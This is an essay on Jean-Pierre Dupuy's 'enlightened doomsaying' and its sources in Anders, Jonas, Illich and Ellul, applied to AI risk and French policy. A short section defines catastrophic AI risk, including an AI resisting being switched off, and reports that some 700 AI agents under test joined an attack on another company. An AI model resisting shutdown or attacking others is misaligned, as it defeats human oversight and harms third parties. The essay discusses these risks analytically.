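# Enlightened doomsaying and the French philosophy of catastrophe, applied to AI

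## The French philosophy of catastrophe and the dispute over AI risk

Enlightened doomsaying (*catastrophisme éclairé*) is a method of reasoning about disasters that the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy set out in a 2002 book. Dupuy argued that people who want to prevent a technological catastrophe should treat it as a real part of their future rather than a mere possibility. He built on the work of two German philosophers, Günther Anders and Hans Jonas, and of Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born critic of industrial society. Jacques Ellul, a French theorist of technology, reached equally dark conclusions independently. These thinkers wrote mainly about nuclear weapons, industry, the mass media and the environment. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar question about how a state should act when a danger has no precedent and nobody agrees on its probability.

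### Anders and Jonas

Günther Anders (1902–1992), born Günther Stern, came from a Jewish family in Breslau. He studied under Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger, as did Jonas and Hannah Arendt, according to Grandjean's *La condition atomique* (2008). In 1933, when the Nazis took power, Anders left for Paris with Arendt, then his wife. He later lived in exile in the United States, where he worked for a time in a factory, and became an Austrian citizen after the war. He wrote some thirty books and never had a university career, according to ULaval Nouvelles' *Günther Anders et le règne de la technique* (2023).

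Anders's central claim is that human beings can make more than they can imagine. He applied it first to the atomic bomb, in his main book, *L'Obsolescence de l'homme* (Anders, 1956). In a 1979 preface he restated it, saying that what we produce exceeds our ability to picture it and our ability to take responsibility for it. A person about to strike a neighbour can see the victim, and the sight holds him back. A technician who does one small task in preparing a nuclear strike sees no victim, and however hard he tries, he cannot feel anything equal to a hundred thousand deaths, so he feels no such inhibition. Anders called this "blindness to the apocalypse". In a 1982 introduction, reproduced on the website Aphelis, he concluded that this gap made a repetition of Hiroshima probable, not just possible.

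Anders found the clearest case in Claude Eatherly, with whom he exchanged letters from 1959 to 1961. Eatherly had piloted the weather plane that gave the *Enola Gay* the go-ahead over Hiroshima. America treated him as a hero, but he fell into depression and committed criminal offences. Anders read the offences as an attempt to have the courts recognise a guilt that everyone denied him. He contrasted Eatherly, who accused himself of having been a cog in a machine, with Adolf Eichmann, who used the same description as a defence. Anders's remedy was for people to stretch their imagination to the size of what they are now able to do, which is the first demand in the "commandments" for the atomic age that he had published in 1957. He also defended exaggeration as a method, comparing it to the microscope, which has to enlarge some things before anyone can see them.

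Anders also held that the atomic age is the last one, however the struggle against the bomb turns out, because states can destroy the weapons but not the knowledge of how to build them. Both ideas seem to carry over to AI, though Anders did not apply them to it himself. Engineers may well build systems whose effects they cannot picture, and nobody can unlearn how to train a model. The comparison is weaker in that Anders asked his readers to imagine the repetition of an event that had happened, whereas people imagining an AI catastrophe have no such precedent, so they have less to work from and more ways to be wrong. Grandjean separately objects that Anders never explained why the survival of humanity is an absolute value. Anders left the question open on purpose, on the grounds that someone who jumps into the water to save a drowning man does not first debate the reasons. Grandjean doubts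 that this excuse still holds when the emergency has lasted sixty years.

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) did try to supply a foundation. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he proposed a "heuristics of fear", under which bad forecasts should weigh more than good ones when the stakes are ultimate. He argued that nobody has the right to wager the whole of humanity's future, even at good odds, because no gain could make up for the loss. He also thought fear was useful because people often learn what they value only when they imagine losing it.

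Dupuy, in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020), quotes Jonas as saying that people prophesy doom to keep it from coming true, and that it would be the height of injustice to mock them afterwards because the worst did not happen. Dupuy points out that if the warning works, the prophet has announced a future that never arrives, and he has to know this while he speaks. Dupuy tries to solve this problem with his theory of "projected time", in which people take one future as fixed and act on it.

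The obvious objection to Jonas's rule is that if a bad forecast outweighs a good one whenever the stakes are high enough, a sufficiently terrible story can block anything, however weak its evidence. French advocates of moderate precaution emphasized this objection. Dupuy (2004) reports in *Les rêves de la raison* that they used the word *catastrophisme* to consign Jonas's disciples to "the hell of the irrational". Dupuy adopted the insult as the name of his own position.

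Anders reached French readers late. He was in France in the 1930s and published two philosophical articles there. He later said that Jean-Paul Sartre had told him they were decisive for *Being and Nothingness*. Yet the manuscript of his main book did not persuade Sartre or Gabriel Marcel to publish it in French, according to Tonaki's *Günther Anders en France* (2013). The first volume appeared in French only in 2002, almost half a century after the original. Tonaki credits the revival largely to Dupuy and to Christophe David, who translated the book. Dupuy opened his *Petite métaphysique des tsunamis* (2005) with a story about Noah that he had found in Anders, and he wrote the preface to the French edition of Anders's Hiroshima writings in 2008.

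Dupuy combined the two Germans' ideas with his training in logic and decision theory, which neither of them had used in this way. He doesn't deserve full credit for introducing the two men to France, since Jonas already had French followers, whom Dupuy's opponents ridiculed, and David's translation came out in the same year as Dupuy's own book on catastrophe.

### Illich and Ellul

Ivan Illich (1926–2002), a Catholic priest born in Vienna who did much of his work in Mexico, argued that past a certain threshold, a tool or an institution begins to defeat its own purpose. His best-known example is the car. In *Energy and Equity* (1974), he added the hours a typical American spent driving to the hours spent working to pay for the car, its fuel and its insurance. The total was some 1,600 hours a year for 7,500 miles, or less than five miles an hour. The harm comes from the car's ordinary success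 and everyone's dependence on it, rather than from a breakdown or an attack. The French edition of the book includes an essay by Dupuy on the time that people believe they have gained. According to Fragnière's *The Two Lives of Ivan Illich* (2011), human autonomy was the concern that ran through all of Illich's work.

In *Et l'Ouphipo fut*, a questionnaire for the history journal of France's national research centre, Dupuy (2009) named Illich as one of his two masters. The other was René Girard, a literary critic who developed a theory of imitative desire and violence. Dupuy said he owed them his break with "polytechnician positivism", the habit of mind of the engineering school that had trained him. Delannoy, reviewing the 2002 book for the journal *Futuribles*, also traced to Illich its underlying argument that the industrial model of development carries the seeds of its own destruction.

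Illich's argument, as applied to AI, is again a reconstruction, and it concerns dependence more than extinction. It fits the worker who hands his judgement over to a system and loses the ability to check the system's work. An official could accept the whole argument and still think that talk of human extinction was overblown.

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) taught law at Bordeaux and wrote both sociology and Protestant theology. His subject was "technique", meaning all the methods chosen for efficiency in every field, of which machines are only one part. He argued that technique develops by a logic that nobody steers. Fabula's *Jacques Ellul, Entre technique et liberté (éd. Patrick Chastenet)*, a notice of a new edition, sums up his thesis as the claim that man now serves technique, which used to serve him. Illich acknowledged a debt to Ellul, but Dupuy does not include Ellul in his list of masters.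 Anders came very close to Ellul's position in 1956, though this does not prove that either man had read the other. He wrote that technique had become our destiny and that the question was no longer what Washington or Moscow did with it but what it did with us.

Dupuy's method presupposes that a society can still avert a disaster if it sees the disaster clearly enough. Ellul's theory gives much less reason for that hope, at least where governments and experts are expected to avert it, because the experts are part of the system he describes.

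### Jean-Pierre Dupuy and the French state

Dupuy was born in 1941, studied at the École polytechnique from 1960 to 1962 and at the École des Mines from 1964 to 1966, and then entered the Corps des Mines (Stanford University, *Jean-Pierre Dupuy*). Polytechnique is the engineering school that has long supplied France's senior technical officials, and the Corps des Mines is the most select of the state engineering bodies its graduates can join. In 1982 he and the writer Jean-Marie Domenach founded a research centre at Polytechnique, the Centre de recherche en épistémologie appliquée (CREA). Dupuy (2013), in *Je n'ai eu qu'un guide dans ma vie intellectuelle : ne pas m'ennuyer*, called it the cradle of cognitive science in France. Its researchers also worked on economics and on the political philosophy of John Rawls. He ran the centre until 1999, and for decades he has taught at Stanford for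 one quarter of each year. Catastrophe became his main theme in 2001.

The leading French philosopher of catastrophe attended the same schools as the people who run French energy and industrial policy, and he remained part of that group. He rose to the rank of *ingénieur général des Mines* and sat on the Conseil général des Mines, a senior body that, according to INET, oversees and regulates industry, energy and the environment. He was also the first chair of the ethics committee of the French nuclear safety authority, according to the abstract of *Time and catastrophe* (2023), an interview with him.

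Dupuy himself was less comfortable with this position. He said in 2009 that he practised philosophy abroad because France despised anyone who left the beaten track. Dupuy (2004) began an article on nanotechnology for the *Annales des Mines*, the mining engineers' journal, by conceding that it seldom printed philosophy, and he promised to avoid obscure jargon. He had access to the state's engineers, but they may not have adopted his philosophy.

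### What AI risk means

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI systems cause mass death or a lasting loss of human control. People could cause such a catastrophe by misusing AI, for example to design a pathogen or disable a country's power supply. An AI system could also cause one by acting against its builders' intentions, perhaps pursuing a goal they did not mean to give it and resisting their attempts to switch it off. Existential AI risk is the part of catastrophic AI risk that concerns human extinction or a permanent loss of control. If a pathogen designed with AI killed ten million people, that would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity would survive and could change course.

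The distinction matters because a person can take the first danger seriously and dismiss the second. Sceptics of existential risk usually doubt that AI systems will acquire the abilities and independence the scenario requires, or argue that focusing on this risk draws attention away from existing harms such as surveillance and discrimination. Those who fear it answer that abilities have grown faster than the means of control, and that a society cannot learn by trial and error from an event it does not survive. Jonas's rule supports this last point but does not help resolve the factual dispute about what AI systems will be able to do.

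In 2026 there was a real example of the loss of control. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August by METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 AI agents under test at OpenAI had joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face. In September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to coordinate the speed of its progress. The break-in was not a catastrophe in the sense just defined, and it does not settle how likely one is.

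### The puzzle

France had a developed literature on how to think about technological catastrophe, and its best-known living author was a state engineer. Yet the French policy elite (ministers and their advisers, senior civil servants, members of official commissions, and the industrialists and scientists they consult) is often said to have mostly treated existential AI risk as exaggerated. If this is true, it needs an explanation.

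The claim could be wrong for more than one reason. French officials may have been less dismissive than their reputation suggests, or may have worried about misuse while rejecting talk of extinction. The literature may also have contained little advice about AI, in which case the French elite could not have neglected it. Dupuy's account of his work at Stanford lists nuclear war, climate change, the energy crisis, the collapse of biodiversity, financial meltdown, and runaway technologies such as synthetic biology and human genome editing, but not AI.

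Claims of influence also need a test, because general prudence is not evidence of influence. A minister who fears AI may have learned the fear from English-language authors such as Nick Bostrom, or from the companies themselves, without having read Jonas. The weakest evidence that would count is an official report or speech that names one of these authors or uses a term that is recognisably theirs. Stronger evidence would be a commission that invites such an author and hears the argument. The strongest would be a rule or public body that would have been designed differently without the idea. A lack of any mention in the documents is harder to interpret, because officials often absorb arguments without naming their source.

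The French state has consulted Dupuy on risk in general. Dupuy (2004), *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé*, the paperback of his 2002 book, notes that he presented a first version of the text on 1 March 2001, at the opening session of a seminar on risk. The Commissariat général du Plan, the state planning commission, organised the seminar with the environment ministry and the finance ministry's forecasting directorate. The central doctrine of French catastrophism was thus first presented to an audience convened by the state. The seminar was not about AI, and the invitation to speak does not show that anyone acted on what he said.

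Dupuy had little faith that they would. In *Principe de précaution et catastrophisme éclairé*, Dupuy (2003) wrote that the experts in the state's technical corps knew what was coming in energy and climate but, for fear of causing a panic, informed only the governments, which did nothing. He blamed politicians who knew little science and could not see beyond five years or the national border. A year later, in *Les rêves de la raison*, he gave another reason, drawn from nanotechnology. The first risk that every official report mentioned was the risk of not being in the race, and he thought that once a government had framed the matter that way, the critical philosopher might as well give up.

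## Dupuy's argument for treating catastrophe as our future

Dupuy published *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé*, subtitled "when the impossible is certain", in 2002. The English translation, *How to Think About Catastrophe*, came out twenty years later (Dupuy, 2022). In the meantime, Dupuy restated the argument in shorter texts for scientists, humanities scholars and mining engineers. In *Making Catastrophe ‘Possible’*, a review of the translation, Childs describes Dupuy's task as making doomsaying possible again.

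Dupuy begins by explaining why people fail to act against dangers they know about. He proposes his unusual theory of time as a remedy for that failure, so its value depends a good deal on whether his explanation is right.

### Knowing without believing

In his 2003 summary of the book, Dupuy wrote that the real reason people neglect a danger is that they cannot believe the worst will happen, and that uncertainty is at most an alibi. In a paper he gave at Stanford in 2005, he wrote that "we do not believe what we know". He therefore rejects the usual explanation, which is that people lack information and which implies that more research will help. This is his main quarrel with the precautionary principle.

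Dupuy relies mainly on the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled learning on 4 August 1914 that Germany had declared war on France. Until that day, war had seemed to him both probable and impossible. When it came, he felt a kind of admiration for how easily something so terrible had passed from the abstract to the concrete. Dupuy draws two conclusions. Before a catastrophe, even people who would call it likely cannot quite believe it will happen to them. Afterwards, it seems part of the normal order of things, and they soon get used to it. Dupuy saw the same pattern after the attacks of 11 September 2001. People remarked that the worst horror had now become possible, as though it had not been possible the day before. Less than a month later, American officials had to remind the public how grave the attacks had been.

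Bergson's theory of possibility accounts for this. He thought that an artist creates the possibility of a work at the same time as the work. Nobody could have picked the painting from a stock of possible paintings before it was made, but once it exists, it seems always to have been possible. Dupuy extends the idea, with some hesitation, to destruction. This makes prevention thankless. People will pay to prevent a disaster only if they believe in it before it happens. If they succeed, the disaster never happens, so it still seems impossible and the money looks wasted.

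In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy recalls Primo Levi's attempt to understand why many European Jews refused to believe in the extermination even on the platform at Auschwitz-Birkenau. Levi quoted an old German adage that things whose existence is not morally possible cannot exist. Dupuy also cites an English researcher's "inverse principle of risk evaluation", which holds that a community acknowledges a risk only to the extent that it thinks it has a solution. Dupuy argues that because giving up what we call progress would disrupt so much, we conclude that no catastrophe is coming.

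The evidence for the diagnosis is thin. Bergson described one man's feelings, and Levi was writing about people who could no longer escape by the time they reached the platform. The inverse principle is more useful because researchers could test it, for instance by telling two groups about the same hazard and offering only one of them a remedy. Another possible explanation for inaction is that people believe in the danger but do nothing because acting would require large sacrifices and mostly benefit others. An oil company, for example, can accept everything climatologists say and keep drilling. If that is the main obstacle, making the catastrophe feel more real will not remove it.

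### The prophet's problem

If Dupuy is right about disbelief, the person giving the warning has to make the catastrophe real to his listeners. Dupuy's favourite example is Anders's retelling of the story of Noah. *Diabolical Diagramming* (2022), an article on Dupuy in the journal *Philosophies*, outlines it. Noah puts on sackcloth and ashes, which custom allowed only to someone mourning a child or a wife. A crowd gathers and asks who has died. He answers that many have, and that the people in the crowd are the dead, because the flood is coming tomorrow and the day after that it "will be something that will have been". That evening people come to help him build the ark, so that what he said will become false.

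Noah's prophecy failed because his warning worked. When God told the prophet Jonah to announce the destruction of Nineveh, Jonah ran away. On Dupuy's reading, he fled because he foresaw that the people would repent, God would spare them, and he would look like a false prophet. Dupuy calls this difficulty "the paradox of Jonas", after both the prophet and the philosopher Hans Jonas, since *Jonas* is the French form of Jonah.

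A prophet who claims to announce the one future that will actually happen is wrong if his listeners prevent it. An ordinary warning does not have this problem. The French traffic service Bison Futé predicts jams on the busiest days of the year so that motorists will choose another day or road. As Dupuy noted in 2020, its forecasters announce what the traffic would be if drivers kept to their plans. If drivers change their plans and the road stays clear, the forecasters have still said nothing false.

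Dupuy is not quite consistent about traffic forecasts. In the 2005 paper he also lists the next day's traffic among the forecasts that resemble prophecy, along with election results and inflation rates. The inconsistency is harmless, because whether a forecast is a conditional warning or a prophecy depends on how the forecaster makes it. A forecaster who publishes the traffic that would occur without any forecast is giving a conditional warning. One who first estimates how many drivers will stay at home after hearing the forecast, and then publishes the traffic that will remain, is a prophet in Dupuy's sense.

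Conditional warnings are honest and free of paradox, but Dupuy thinks they leave the listener too comfortable. In *Penser les événements extrêmes*, Dupuy (2010) mocks the "supermarket metaphysics" in which possible futures are like goods we can choose from. Someone who thinks this way can fully accept a warning and still assume that events will take a different course.

### Occurring time and projected time

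Dupuy calls the ordinary view of time "occurring time" (*temps de l'histoire*). It is shaped like a decision tree, with a single fixed past and a future that branches at every choice. We prevent a catastrophe by moving onto a branch that does not contain it, and the catastrophe then remains forever something that could have happened.

"Projected time" (*temps du projet*) is a loop in which people react to the future they expect, and their reactions cause it. While they deliberate, they treat that future as fixed. An event that never happens was therefore never possible, so nobody in projected time can prevent anything in the usual sense, since prevention means stopping something that could have happened.

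For Dupuy, the past can depend on the future without being caused by it. *Diabolical Diagramming* illustrates this with a man writing in Ankara. If he were in New York now, he could not have been in Ankara a second ago, so his past would have to be different, but being in New York now would not have caused his earlier location. In occurring time, a person who considers acting differently holds the past fixed and lets the future vary, while in projected time he holds the future fixed and lets the past vary. His actions cause the future in both cases. Dupuy had worked on such questions in decision theory for years, including in a 1992 paper on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted the choice.

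Dupuy reconciles a fixed future with human freedom by arguing that an event becomes necessary only when it happens. Until then it may not happen, but afterwards it is true that it was always going to. In January 1995, for example, a leading French polling institute announced that if Édouard Balladur won the presidential election in May, people would be able to say that the election had been over before it began. Jacques Chirac won, but Dupuy thinks the pollsters had described exactly how an outcome comes to look inevitable. He also cites a play by Henry de Montherlant in which Cato reports that people call Caesar inevitable. Pompey replies that this will stop being true as soon as someone blocks Caesar's path, and Cato observes that nobody does, which Dupuy takes to show that fate is made up of our own failures to act.

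Dupuy openly acknowledges that his theory requires giving up a plausible belief. Diodorus Cronus, a Greek logician of Aristotle's time, argued that three plausible statements cannot all be true: that the past is fixed, that nothing impossible follows from something possible, and that some possible things never happen. In projected time the third is false, so a motorist who avoided a jam must say that he could never have been stuck in it, which most people would find absurd. According to *Diabolical Diagramming*, Dupuy asks only that a metaphysics be consistent and useful for the problem at hand, not that people accept it as the truth about time. He appeals to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who held that we may choose one geometry over another because it is more convenient.

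Dupuy also has an ethical reason for looking at the present from the future. At the end of the film *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore imagines future generations asking what their parents were thinking. Greenpeace posters at the Copenhagen climate summit showed heads of government, ten years older, apologising for having done nothing. Dupuy thinks that such messages have a serious basis in what philosophers call moral luck, the idea that the rightness of an act can depend on how it turns out. For Dupuy, a gambler who bets on black when two-thirds of the balls in an urn are black was right to do so even if a white one comes out. But if a drunk driver skids over a pedestrian crossing, the law and most people's moral judgement will treat him quite differently depending on whether the crossing was empty or a child was there. Dupuy believes that humanity is in the driver's position as it develops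 its technical powers. Nobody can yet say whether the choice to develop them was right, but we can already know that our descendants will judge it by the result.

The argument is weaker for anyone who thinks the two drivers are equally guilty and one of them was lucky. Dupuy concedes that moral luck is controversial and that people have used it to excuse abominations. He quotes Eichmann's lawyer, who said his client had committed the kind of crime that earns the highest decorations if you win and the gallows if you lose.

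### A future that survives its own announcement

Within projected time, the prophet has to find a future that will still come about after his listeners have reacted to his announcement of it. In mathematics, a fixed point is a value that an operation leaves unchanged. Dupuy calls such a future an "endogenous fixed point" because it arises from the relation between the prophet and his audience rather than being imposed from outside.

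Dupuy's best example is the French economic Plan. After the war the state drew up five-year plans in consultation with industry and others, and Pierre Massé was in charge of them in the 1960s. The economist Roger Guesnerie described the aim as an image of the future "sufficiently optimistic to be desirable and sufficiently credible" to set off the actions that would bring it about. A steelmaker who expects carmakers to expand will build another furnace, and the carmakers, expecting cheap steel, will expand. If planners had promised to triple the economy in five years, nobody would have believed them or acted to make it happen. Dupuy stresses that the image must lead people to bring it about, since otherwise planners could choose any utopia.

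Dupuy then tries to invert the formula: doomsayers should seek an image of the future repulsive enough and credible enough to trigger the actions that would prevent it. He acknowledges that this is self-contradictory. If people prevent the catastrophe, it was never the future, so it cannot be the fixed point on which they coordinated.

Dupuy's solution is to add three words, "barring an accident". In the announced future, people avoid the catastrophe, but not with certainty. In 2005 and 2010 he gave the accident a small probability, ε (epsilon). He wrote that deterrence by the image of catastrophe works with probability 1−ε *because* it has a probability ε of failing. If ε were zero, the catastrophe would no longer be part of the future, so it would stop frightening people and they would stop doing what kept it away.

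### A numerical illustration

A simple calculation, which is not Dupuy's, makes the idea easier to follow. Suppose that a certain catastrophe has a 60 per cent chance of happening if nobody takes any notice of it. A public body announces a risk *p*, everyone believes the figure, and the higher it is, the more they do. Suppose that their efforts bring the actual risk down to

0.6 × (1 − *p*).

If the body announces 60 per cent, people react strongly, the actual risk falls to 24 per cent, and the body looks alarmist. If it announces 10 per cent, people do little, the actual risk is 54 per cent, and the body looks complacent. The forecast is accurate only if the announced risk, *p*, equals the actual risk after people react, 0.6(1 − *p*). Setting *p* = 0.6(1 − *p*) gives 1.6*p* = 0.6, so *p* = 0.375, or 37.5 per cent.

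Now suppose people react more strongly, so that the actual risk is 0.6 × (1 − *p*)⁴. The self-consistent figure drops to about 22 per cent. With an exponent of 20 it is about 9 per cent, and with an exponent of 100 about 3 per cent. It never reaches zero, because if zero were announced, people would have no reason to act and the risk would return to 60 per cent. The remaining risk corresponds to Dupuy's "barring an accident".

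Such a figure does not always exist. If people responded to any announced risk above zero by removing the danger completely, announcing zero would produce a risk of 60 per cent and announcing anything else would produce a risk of zero, so no announcement would come true. Dupuy was describing this kind of break when he said that his reasoning fails at ε = 0. It can also happen if a society ignores every warning below some threshold and panics above it.

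Even where a self-consistent figure exists, a forecaster may not find it by trial and error. Suppose the danger returns every year, and each time he announces the risk that resulted from his last announcement. With the milder reaction, if he starts at 60 per cent, his next figures are 24, 46, 33 and 40, and they gradually approach 37.5. With the stronger one (the fourth power), they end up swinging between about 3 and 54 per cent, so he alarms the public one year and reassures it the next. To be sure of finding the self-consistent figure, he has to understand his audience well enough to calculate it in advance.

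There is also a moral difficulty. If the body announces that the catastrophe is certain and everyone believes it, the actual risk in both versions is zero. A truthful forecaster therefore leaves people exposed to a danger that a liar would have removed. The best argument for telling the truth is that the lie will probably work only once. People will remember that the catastrophe didn't happen, and Jonas's plea not to mock such forecasters may not protect the liar much.

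### Why Dupuy refuses probabilities

Dupuy would not accept this calculation as a model of his argument. In the 2020 article he says that one cannot assign probabilities to the kind of future he means. A probability divides the possibilities into alternatives, so that either the catastrophe happens or it doesn't. The future in projected time has no alternatives. It contains both the catastrophe and its avoidance, a condition Dupuy calls "indeterminacy". He took the word from quantum mechanics, where a particle can be in a superposition of two states. Even in 2010, when he was still using ε, he warned readers not to treat failure and success as two branches of a fork. He compared the failure to a slip of the pen in a text already written.

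Dupuy wants a prophecy of doom to be mainly an announcement that people will escape, with the catastrophe still visible behind it. His model is the legal practice of publishing a dissenting opinion. When the US Supreme Court is divided, the majority's opinion becomes the court's, but the court also publishes the minority's, which contradicts it. Philip K. Dick built his story *The Minority Report* around three seers who may disagree in this way about a coming crime. Dupuy also gives a nuclear near miss as an example.

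Dupuy's second reason concerns knowledge. The catastrophes he has in mind are singular events, so nobody can count how often they occur. Decision theorists instead use subjective probabilities, which express how willing a person is to bet on an outcome. Dupuy objects that these probabilities reflect only the consistency of the person's choices, not any regularity in the world.

The calculation assumes the figure of 60 per cent and an exact curve for the public's reaction, but nobody has either for an unprecedented event. Its answer of 37.5 per cent is the chance of ending up on one branch rather than the other, so it belongs to occurring time. It also leaves out how the image of a catastrophe affects people who have trouble believing in it. It does show that a forecast must still hold after people react to it, and that some danger must remain.

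Dupuy's refusal to use probabilities creates problems. Physicists use superpositions to calculate the probabilities of what they will observe, so the quantum comparison gives little reason to reject them. By 2020 Dupuy was choosing not to insist on it. He also says that the "weight" of the catastrophe should be as small as possible, and infinitesimal for a world nuclear war. If the weight is not a probability, he needs to explain what makes it small or large, since an official deciding between a cheap safeguard and an expensive one would want to know.

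*Diabolical Diagramming* offers a way to make the theory consistent without numbers. In its reconstruction, the doomsayer, like Noah, picks a moment *after* the catastrophe and says that by then the catastrophe will necessarily have happened. If that moment arrives and nothing has happened, his statement becomes false from then on, although it was true when he made it. Dupuy allows this because he holds that the truth of a claim about what is possible or necessary depends on when someone makes it. This removes the contradiction, but someone who had rearranged his life around the prediction might still feel that the doomsayer was wrong.

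Dupuy claims that the catastrophe is necessary, which is a feature of the event, and not that it is certain, which is a state of someone's knowledge. People have often credited him with the simpler view that we have the best chance of avoiding a catastrophe if we regard it as certain, and the subtitle of his own book added to the confusion. He calls that view absurd and denies having held it. To show why certainty does harm, he quotes the German philosopher Karl Jaspers, who wrote that whoever is sure of war helps to bring it about, while whoever is sure of peace becomes careless and drifts into war.

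### Is the prophet lying?

In the 2020 article, Dupuy says that the traditional prophet uses a ruse. The prophet pretends to read a message from the future, when he has worked out how his listeners will react and chosen his announcement accordingly. Dupuy adds that the ruse works better if the listeners don't know they are taking part. The prophet's prediction may be true, but he deceives people about how he knows it and lets them think that the outcome doesn't depend on them. A government scientist who did this would be manipulating the public, and if anyone found out, people would trust his next warning much less.

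In Dupuy's more democratic version, the group, or its representatives, acts as its own prophet. Everyone agrees to treat a certain future as fixed, while knowing that it depends on what they do. Predicting the future and choosing it as a goal then become the same thing, as they did in the French Plan. Nobody is deceived, because everyone knows the fixed future is a convention.

This answers the charge of lying, but it may make Dupuy's method less effective. He set out to overcome disbelief, and people who cannot believe in a real danger may not be moved by a future they have agreed to treat as real. In 2010 he wrote that we should believe in fate exactly as we believe in a fiction. He could reply that novels make people cry and that companies can plan around targets they know a committee has negotiated. Both points are fair, but a reader can close a novel without consequence, and a company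 may profit from following the plan.

Coordinating to avoid a catastrophe is much harder than coordinating to reach a desired future, because individuals can profit from not cooperating. In the Plan, a steelmaker who expected the others to invest had good reason to invest too, so the shared image of the future was self-reinforcing. But someone who expects everyone else to cut their emissions can benefit without cutting his own, and a shared image of catastrophe does not remove that temptation.

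*Diabolical Diagramming* similarly objects that Dupuy's scheme needs wide agreement, including from powerful people who profit from the present course and may expect to escape its consequences. The article retells Douglas Rushkoff's story of meeting five wealthy men, one of whom was building an underground bunker. They spent an hour discussing how to control their guards after society had collapsed and money was worthless. The men already believed in the catastrophe, but they took it as fixed and made arrangements for themselves. Dupuy's theory does little to address people like them.

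### What the metaphysics adds

A sceptic could accept much of this and still drop projected time. An honest adviser can tell people what will happen if they do nothing, and also what he expects to happen once they have heard him. Economists routinely make the second kind of forecast using rational expectations, the idea that people's forecasts already allow for the effects of everyone acting on them. Dupuy notes that Guesnerie's formula reflects this idea. Economists still treat the future as branching, so the loop between forecast and reaction doesn't require a new theory of time.

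The remaining claim is that people act more firmly on a future they regard as fixed. Since Dupuy judges a metaphysics by its usefulness, he needs evidence that this one is useful, but his restatements of the argument offer only examples. He did ask whether such difficult constructions were worth the trouble. In 2003, 2005 and 2010 he answered, in almost the same words, that the main obstacle is conceptual, because we have acquired the means to destroy ourselves without changing how we think. That answer restates the problem without showing that regarding the future as fixed helps solve it.

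Some critics suspect that it could do the opposite. According to *Diabolical Diagramming*, the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas objects that the method would be hard to put into practice and that people might simply sit back and hope for luck. Dupuy has conceded that enlightened doomsaying is "not a blueprint for political action". *Diabolical Diagramming* prefers a view of time from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, in which many futures influence the present and small disruptions can spread. It argues that people facing much stronger opponents will fight harder if they know that the outcome is still open. That contradicts Dupuy's view of what motivates people, and the article has no more experimental support for its claim than Dupuy has for his.

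How well Dupuy's argument works may depend on the danger. Gillouard (2020), in *L'éthique en temps de catastrophe*, asks how catastrophist thinking could move people to keep the Earth habitable, and holds that we must consider whether a thinker places the catastrophe in the future or sees it as already under way. Noah's trick depends on a flood that has not started, so it is harder to apply to a slow disaster, in which people are already getting used to each stage.

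Dupuy came closest to showing a practical benefit in 2010, with an argument borrowed from the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot. He said it had not occurred to him when he wrote the book. In the argument, a country under permanent fog is full of ponds, lakes and oceans. Their sizes follow a fractal distribution, so those larger than any given size have an average size that is a fixed multiple of it. A sailor crossing one of them cannot see the far shore until he is within a day of it. If the multiple is 1.5, then after ten days he should expect a total crossing of fifteen days, and after a hundred days he should expect 150. The longer he has sailed, the further away he should think the shore is, so he is most confident that it is far off just before it appears.

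Dupuy thought this was how the 2008 financial crisis took people by surprise. The longer Bernard Madoff's fraud lasted, the more reason he had to suppose it would continue, though he must have known it would end. Dupuy concluded that we should grow more wary as the objective reasons for optimism increase. He argued that we can see this only by imagining that the end has already come.

The argument is ingenious, but Dupuy is wrong to give as his reason that the end is probably near. In a distribution of this kind, the chance of sighting land on any given day falls as the voyage goes on, so a long calm is no sign that the end is near. It does follow that the end will come as a shock whenever it comes, and the sailor can know this on the first day. A bank could act on that by building up reserves during a boom. An ordinary statistician could give the same advice, but someone in the habit of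 looking back from the end might be more likely to take it.

### What the argument would ask of a warning about AI

Dupuy built his argument around nuclear war, energy and the climate, so applying it to AI is a reconstruction. The 2005 paper comes closest to addressing AI. Dupuy opens it by citing the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wrote in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species.

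Someone warning about AI in Dupuy's way would first have to find out whether his listeners accept the danger but fail to act on it, or doubt that it exists. Dupuy's phrase "We do not believe what we know" describes a minister who accepts that AI could cause a disaster but runs his department as though it could not, rather than a researcher who has looked at the arguments and thinks the machines in question will never exist. Dupuy could say that the experts knew about the climate, but experts on AI disagree about the danger itself, and that dispute calls for evidence. Treating the sceptics as people in denial would be unfair and would probably annoy them.

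Under Dupuy's method, a warning to listeners of the first kind should be concrete. Noah dressed as a mourner and told the crowd who was dead, rather than giving them a percentage. A warning about AI in this style would describe the day after a particular failure, including the hospitals or power stations it had disabled, and trace the failure back to decisions people are making now. For the reasons Jaspers gave, it would not say that extinction is certain or promise that everything will be fine.

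When a warning includes a number, the speaker should say how they assume people will react to it. Interviewers like to ask AI researchers for their probability of catastrophe. In the illustration above, two researchers who hold the same view could seem to disagree sharply. One could answer 60 per cent, meaning the risk if nobody responds, and the other 37.5 per cent, meaning the risk after people have heard the figure and acted on it.

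A warning about AI may also make matters worse. Saying that a technology could overpower humanity implies that it is extremely powerful, and some companies and governments may respond by trying to get it first. Suppose that the risk is 30 per cent if nobody mentions it, and that announcing a risk of *p* raises it to 0.3 + 0.5*p*. The self-consistent announcement is then 60 per cent, twice the risk under silence. The forecast would be accurate, but publishing it would have done harm, so Dupuy's condition that the loop must close ensures only that a prophecy comes true.

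His method also needs someone to choose the catastrophe. In 2003 Dupuy described it as reasoning as if a possible catastrophe will necessarily happen. He insisted that this does not turn every passing fear into a certainty, and that it should make people stricter about what they count as possible. But he gave no test for which dangers qualify. A French official might sincerely believe that the real disaster would be for France to fall behind the United States and China in AI. The official could treat that decline as a fixed part of the country's future, describe it vividly, and urge the country to prevent it by building faster.

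## Nuclear deterrence as a model for AI risk

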